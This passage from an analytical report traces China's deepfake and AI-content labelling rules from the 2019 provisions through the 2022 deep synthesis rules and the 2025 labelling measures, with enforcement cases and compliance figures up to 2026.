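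Because the four agencies issued these provisions as a numbered order, they could attach a penalty. Under Article 31, a provider that breaks the labelling rule first gets a warning and a deadline to comply. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, officials suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The ban on false news has no such fine. Article 32 refers officials to other laws for violations of that ban, as Article 18 had done in 2019.

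### Failure, or a first version?

The summons is the best evidence that the CAC wrote new rules because the 2019 provisions had failed. Fourteen months after Article 10 took effect, some of the largest internet companies in China had launched new products without the required assessments. But the 2018 rules already required those assessments, so both sets of rules had failed to secure them, and the summons does not show whether platforms were labelling deepfakes. The fine in the algorithm provisions suggests that officials regretted the lack of one in 2019. However, rules of that rank usually contain fines, and the drafters may not have been thinking about the 2019 provisions at all.

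If Chinese regulators often issue a quick first version of a rule and expect to replace it, as Sheehan describes, however, new rules were coming whether or not the 2019 provisions worked. The CAC's technical committee was asking companies about deepfake software in January 2020, the month the provisions took effect, which suggests the agency did not consider the subject closed. Later drafters also kept much of the 2019 text. The two duties in the algorithm provisions came from it, and Han Kun traces the rumour-rebuttal mechanism in the January 2022 draft to Article 13 of the 2019 provisions. Regulators would probably have copied less if they thought those provisions had failed.

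This explanation fits almost any outcome, since an agency can describe any rule it replaces as a first version. In a real trial, the agency would check the results, for example by counting labelled clips or asking platforms how they interpreted "non-authentic". Sheehan describes officials learning about the technology from companies and academics, but does not mention a review of how the 2019 provisions had worked.

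The CAC probably expected to regulate deepfakes again, but the party outline influenced the timing more than any lesson from enforcement did. When the CAC published its draft rules on deep synthesis in January 2022, an accompanying article presented them as a response to the Central Committee's call.

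## The 2022 deep synthesis rules and labelling up to 2026

In the note accompanying its January 2022 draft, the CAC justified new rules by citing the party's instructions and criminals' use of synthetic media to defame people, impersonate them for fraud and spread illegal content. It also wanted to refine earlier texts, including the 2019 provisions, into dedicated rules that would be easier to apply. The note, which DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) reprints in Chinese, mentions company visits, expert seminars and a study of regulation in China and abroad, but doesn't describe how the 2019 provisions had worked.

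The CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security signed the final rules on 25 November 2022, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023. The culture ministry and the NRTA, which had signed the 2019 rules, did not sign these. Under Article 24, companies that offer online cultural services or audiovisual programmes must still follow those two agencies' rules.

### Duty by duty

The table compares the Chinese text of the 2019 provisions with that of the final 2022 rules.

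| Duty | 2019 provisions | 2022 deep synthesis rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Public services for making, publishing or spreading audio and video (Art. 2) | Online services that generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes (Arts. 2, 23) | More media, but only synthesis services |
| Who must label | Service providers and users (Art. 11) | Deep synthesis providers (Art. 17) | Users' duty dropped |
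| Trigger for a conspicuous label | Non-authentic audio or video made with deep learning, virtual reality and the like (Art. 11) | Five kinds of service, where the public might be confused or misled (Art. 17) | Sharpened |
| Embedded label | None | A mark that does not interfere with use, on all output (Art. 16) | Added |
| Detection | Platforms deploy technology to identify illegal and non-authentic clips (Art. 12) | Providers review what users enter and what the tool produces (Art. 10) | Replaced |
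| Unlabelled content | Platforms stop it until it has a label (Art. 12) | None | Dropped |
| False news | Ban on providers and users (Art. 11) | Same ban (Art. 6) | Carried over, now also for text and images |
| Rumour rebuttal | Platforms rebut rumours spread with fake images, audio or video (Art. 13) | Providers rebut any false information spread with deep synthesis (Art. 11) | Carried over and widened |
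| Security assessment | New services with media attributes or mobilisation functions (Art. 10) | New products able to sway opinion or mobilise people (Art. 20); tools for faces, voices and sensitive scenes (Art. 15) | Carried over and widened |
| Algorithm filing | None | Providers able to sway opinion or mobilise people, and their technology suppliers (Art. 19) | Added |
| Consent for editing faces and voices | No specific rule | Providers prompt users to inform the person and obtain separate consent (Art. 14) | Added |
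| Removing labels | No rule | Nobody may use technical means to delete, alter or hide them (Art. 18) | Added |
| Penalties | Under older laws and rules (Art. 18) | Under other laws and administrative regulations, heavier for serious consequences (Art. 22) | Carried over in substance |

The 2019 provisions did not settle whether the platform or the user should add the label. Article 17 of the 2022 rules assigns this to the company that runs the synthesis tool, which knows its output is synthetic without using a detector. The company must add the label if its service is one of five listed kinds. For other services, it only has to offer a labelling function and tell users that they may use it.

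The 2022 rules don't require labels on deepfakes that people make without a service. Xiao would have had to label the Yang Mi clips under the 2019 provisions, but nobody has to under the 2022 rules because no provider is involved.

The word "non-authentic" also disappeared. The final rules require a label if a service "might cause confusion or mislead the public", in the English version in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). The January draft would have required one on every face swap. A comedy clip with a friend's face in it probably no longer needs a label, though the tool must still embed a mark in the file. But the company has to judge the risk of confusion before it knows where the user will post the clip. A face swap that amuses the friend's relatives may fool strangers, so it is safer for the company to label everything.

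The drafters removed two other clauses, one in Article 15 of the draft that repeated the 2019 duty to stop unlabelled content and one in Article 22 that set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. They may have thought both redundant, because the algorithm provisions, in force since March 2022, already required platforms to add missing labels and set fines for those that refused. That explains the first deletion better than the second, since the existing fine does not clearly apply to a toolmaker whose output lacks a label.

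Article 14 requires companies to prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice they edit, but does not require companies to check that users did so. This consent rule is weaker than some summaries suggest. The Diplomat (2023) wrote that the rules prohibit making deepfakes "without user consent", which overstates the requirement and misidentifies whose consent is needed.

### Stability and expression

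Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi criticised the draft in *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2022). They argued that it would make platforms more responsible for preserving social stability, which could reduce online freedoms. They also saw it as evidence that the Communist Party was ready to protect itself against threats from new technologies.

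The draft would have banned all "false information" made with deep synthesis, but Article 6 of the final text narrows this to false news, as in the 2019 provisions. The drafters also added harm to the "image of the nation" to the activities listed in Article 6, which may change little because the article covers only what other laws already prohibit. They added the nation's image to Article 15 as well, so a tool that can edit scenes involving it now needs a security assessment.

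The criticism of these content controls seems right. A company that must verify its users' identities, review what they type and report illegal or "negative" material has an obvious reason to refuse a joke about a political leader, whether or not it is labelled. The case against the labels is weaker. They restrict speech less than a ban does, and they help combat the fraud and defamation that the CAC cited as its reasons. Their main harm is to anonymity. The draft said explicitly that the embedded mark and the provider's logs should make content traceable. The final Article 16 omits that phrase but keeps both the mark and the logs.

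### How the 2025 labelling measures work

Rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also require labels, though the 2022 rules already covered chatbots and image generators. On 7 March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the industry and police ministries and the NRTA issued the labelling measures (*人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*), which took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures are a notice, like the 2019 provisions, and create no fines. But a mandatory national standard took effect on the same day and supplied the kind of technical detail that companies had lacked in 2020.

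An AI service that generates a realistic video for a user must put a conspicuous label on the opening frame and near the player, and the downloaded file must contain a label too. The service must also embed a label in the file's metadata, which viewers do not normally see. This label identifies the video as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a content number. Digital watermarks, which are harder to remove, are optional.

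The service can label audio with a spoken notice or a short rhythm. The rhythm is Morse code for "AI" (short–long, then short–short), according to an article by Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

When the user uploads the flood video, the platform has to check the metadata. What it tells viewers depends on what it finds:

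| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| An embedded label | The video is AI-generated |
| No embedded label, but the user declares the video synthetic | The video may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The video is suspected to be AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform adds its name or code and a content number to the metadata. To save platforms money, the file only has to include the most recent platform's details, so it does not list every platform that has carried the video.

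Users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it and use the platform's labelling function. They can also ask the AI service for a version with no visible label. The service may provide one if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, but it must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or supply tools for doing so. The word "maliciously" is new, as Article 18 of the 2022 rules had banned removal by technical means whatever the motive.

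The measures bring back the user's duty from 2019 and extend it to text and images, whether or not anyone could mistake the content for something real. Read literally, the measures require a user to declare an AI-made cartoon even if it would mislead nobody and the generator's provider therefore did not have to label it visibly.

They only partly revive the platform's duty to detect. Platforms must read metadata, but Yu Yonghe writes that the system does not require them to detect AI content by other means, because many lack the technology. The third row of the table therefore depends on how thoroughly a platform chooses to check. The remedy for a missing label is also milder than in 2019, since the platform adds the label itself and doesn't have to take the video down first.

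### Enforcement from 2023 to 2026

The first case that the press linked to the 2022 rules was mainly about false news rather than labelling. In May 2023, police in Gansu province announced that they had detained a man surnamed Hong, whom they accused of using AI to concoct false information. Hong had used ChatGPT to write different versions of an invented report that a train accident had killed nine people, and had posted them through several accounts on the publishing platform Baijiahao. The South China Morning Post's *China detains man for allegedly generating fake train crash news* called this the first publicised detention since the rules took effect. He was not necessarily detained under those rules, because Chinese authorities had been pursuing people for false news online since at least 2013. Article 17 did not require Hong, as a user, to label the story.

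The CAC took action over the labels themselves after the 2025 measures. On 25 November 2025 it announced that it had dealt with a batch of apps, some for leaving out visible or embedded labels and others for failing to check metadata or give users a way to declare AI content. Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, a law firm's newsletter, reports that the CAC summoned the operators, set deadlines for corrections and had apps removed from stores. Eleven days earlier, the CAC had announced action against more than 11,000 accounts that impersonated public figures, many of them to sell goods. That was a separate campaign against deception, so the total does not measure how many accounts lacked labels.

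TechNode reports that regulators penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* dates the announcement to 12 February 2026. These figures cover more than labelling failures, because the violations included made-up incidents and impersonation of public figures, which would have been illegal even with a label.

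The clearest labelling case came on 28 April 2026, when the CAC publicly named three ByteDance products for poor labelling: the video editor Jianying, the chatbot app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng. TechNode, which calls Jianying CapCut and Jimeng Dreamina AI, reports that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 generative AI rules and the labelling measures. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists summonses, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the staff responsible. Neither report mentions a fine against the company. ByteDance is one of China's largest internet companies, and the CAC is not known to have publicly named the products of such a company for poor labelling under the 2019 provisions.

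In May 2026 the CAC extended mandatory labelling from AI content to short videos in general. MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026) reports that platforms had until the end of the month to make labelling a compulsory step before publication, and that they also had to review existing videos. Users must choose from six options, including "contains AI-generated content", "contains fictional or acted content" and "no label needed". The label for fictional or acted content applies to staged scenes filmed with an ordinary camera, which none of the earlier rules on synthetic media covered.

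By 10 July, platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos, penalised over 21,000 accounts and added or corrected labels about 1.275 million times, according to 科技日报's *短视频内容标注不规范？中央网信办从严处置* (2026). These totals cover every kind of label. All the cases the CAC described were staged fiction, such as a fake delivery rider with a child, and none concerned the use of AI.

Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported on 2 September that a national campaign had removed 5.61 million items, the biggest of the reported totals, and dealt with 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. This total is the least informative about labels because Xinhua gives no separate figure for missing ones.

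Five days later the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on AI disputes. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), nobody may make or distribute a recognisable digital replica of another person without consent, and victims facing serious and irreversible harm can ask for an injunction. Xinhua mentions no exception for labelled replicas.

The NRTA announced in September 2026 that broadcast and online programmes using AI must carry labels, as 澎湃新闻's *广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加标识，严禁AI魔改* (2026) reports. It has also proposed requiring a prominent label in every episode of a short drama made with AI, according to Jiemian's *China proposes AI-labeling requirement for short-form dramas*.

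### How much AI content carries a label?

Nobody outside the government and the companies seems to know how much AI-generated content on public platforms is labelled as the rules require. Yu Yonghe gives the fullest official figures, which cover the first four months of the 2025 measures. In that time, the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion items, and platforms such as Douyin and Weibo added notices to more than 220 million. Most chatbot answers and many images never reach a public platform, so the gap between the two numbers is not evidence of evasion. But Yu Yonghe doesn't say how many AI-generated items appeared on the platforms without a notice, so the compliance rate could be high or low.

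Yu Yonghe also cites a survey by the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, which issued the technical guidance on labelling. A month after the measures took effect, 76.4% of the internet users surveyed had noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them recognise AI content. The survey covered only what people noticed, so it does not measure how many convincing fakes lacked labels.

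The nearest thing to an outside check was a test by the state broadcaster. In 央视新闻's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026), a reporter tried to post videos on 12 platforms in June 2026. Ten required a choice among the six labels, but JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao published with one click, although both had been in the CAC's pilot since March. The reporter checked only whether the menu appeared, and a user could still choose "no label needed" for a deepfake.

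In Europe, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) audited how social media platforms label AI content, partly because official data on the subject was inadequate. It found that platforms' reports to a European database mostly concerned removal or demotion and offered little insight into labels. The Chinese campaign totals are similarly uninformative about labelling. Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable audit of Chinese platforms.

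Even a high rate of labelling would not prevent all deception. In October 2026 the state broadcaster reported on AI-generated boys called "Xiaohai" who wept on camera about poverty and single-parent homes. Older viewers bought goods to help them, and some travelled by train to visit one of the boys. In *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (2026), the newspaper Workers' Daily (工人日报) used the case to ask why labels still fail to stop false information.

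### Are the 2019 provisions still in force?

The 2019 rules are probably still in force. Neither the 2022 rules nor the 2025 measures contain a clause repealing them, although the CAC could have repealed them in a separate notice. In January 2022, the CAC still listed them among the texts it was building on.

Since then, officials have largely stopped using the 2019 provisions. Article 1 of the 2025 measures lists the Cybersecurity Law and three sets of departmental rules as their legal basis, but not the 2019 provisions. Press accounts of the April 2026 case against ByteDance's apps do not mention them either. Yu Yonghe's history of labelling begins with the algorithm provisions of 2021, which Yu credits with introducing labels "for the first time" at the stage where platforms spread content. But Article 12 of the 2019 provisions had already dealt with unlabelled deepfakes at that stage.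 Yu may have left it out because it covered only audio and video, or because the CAC no longer considers the provisions part of the system.

No later text clearly cancels the detection duty in Article 12. If the provisions are still in force, a video platform that relies on Yu Yonghe's statement that detection is optional could be breaching them.
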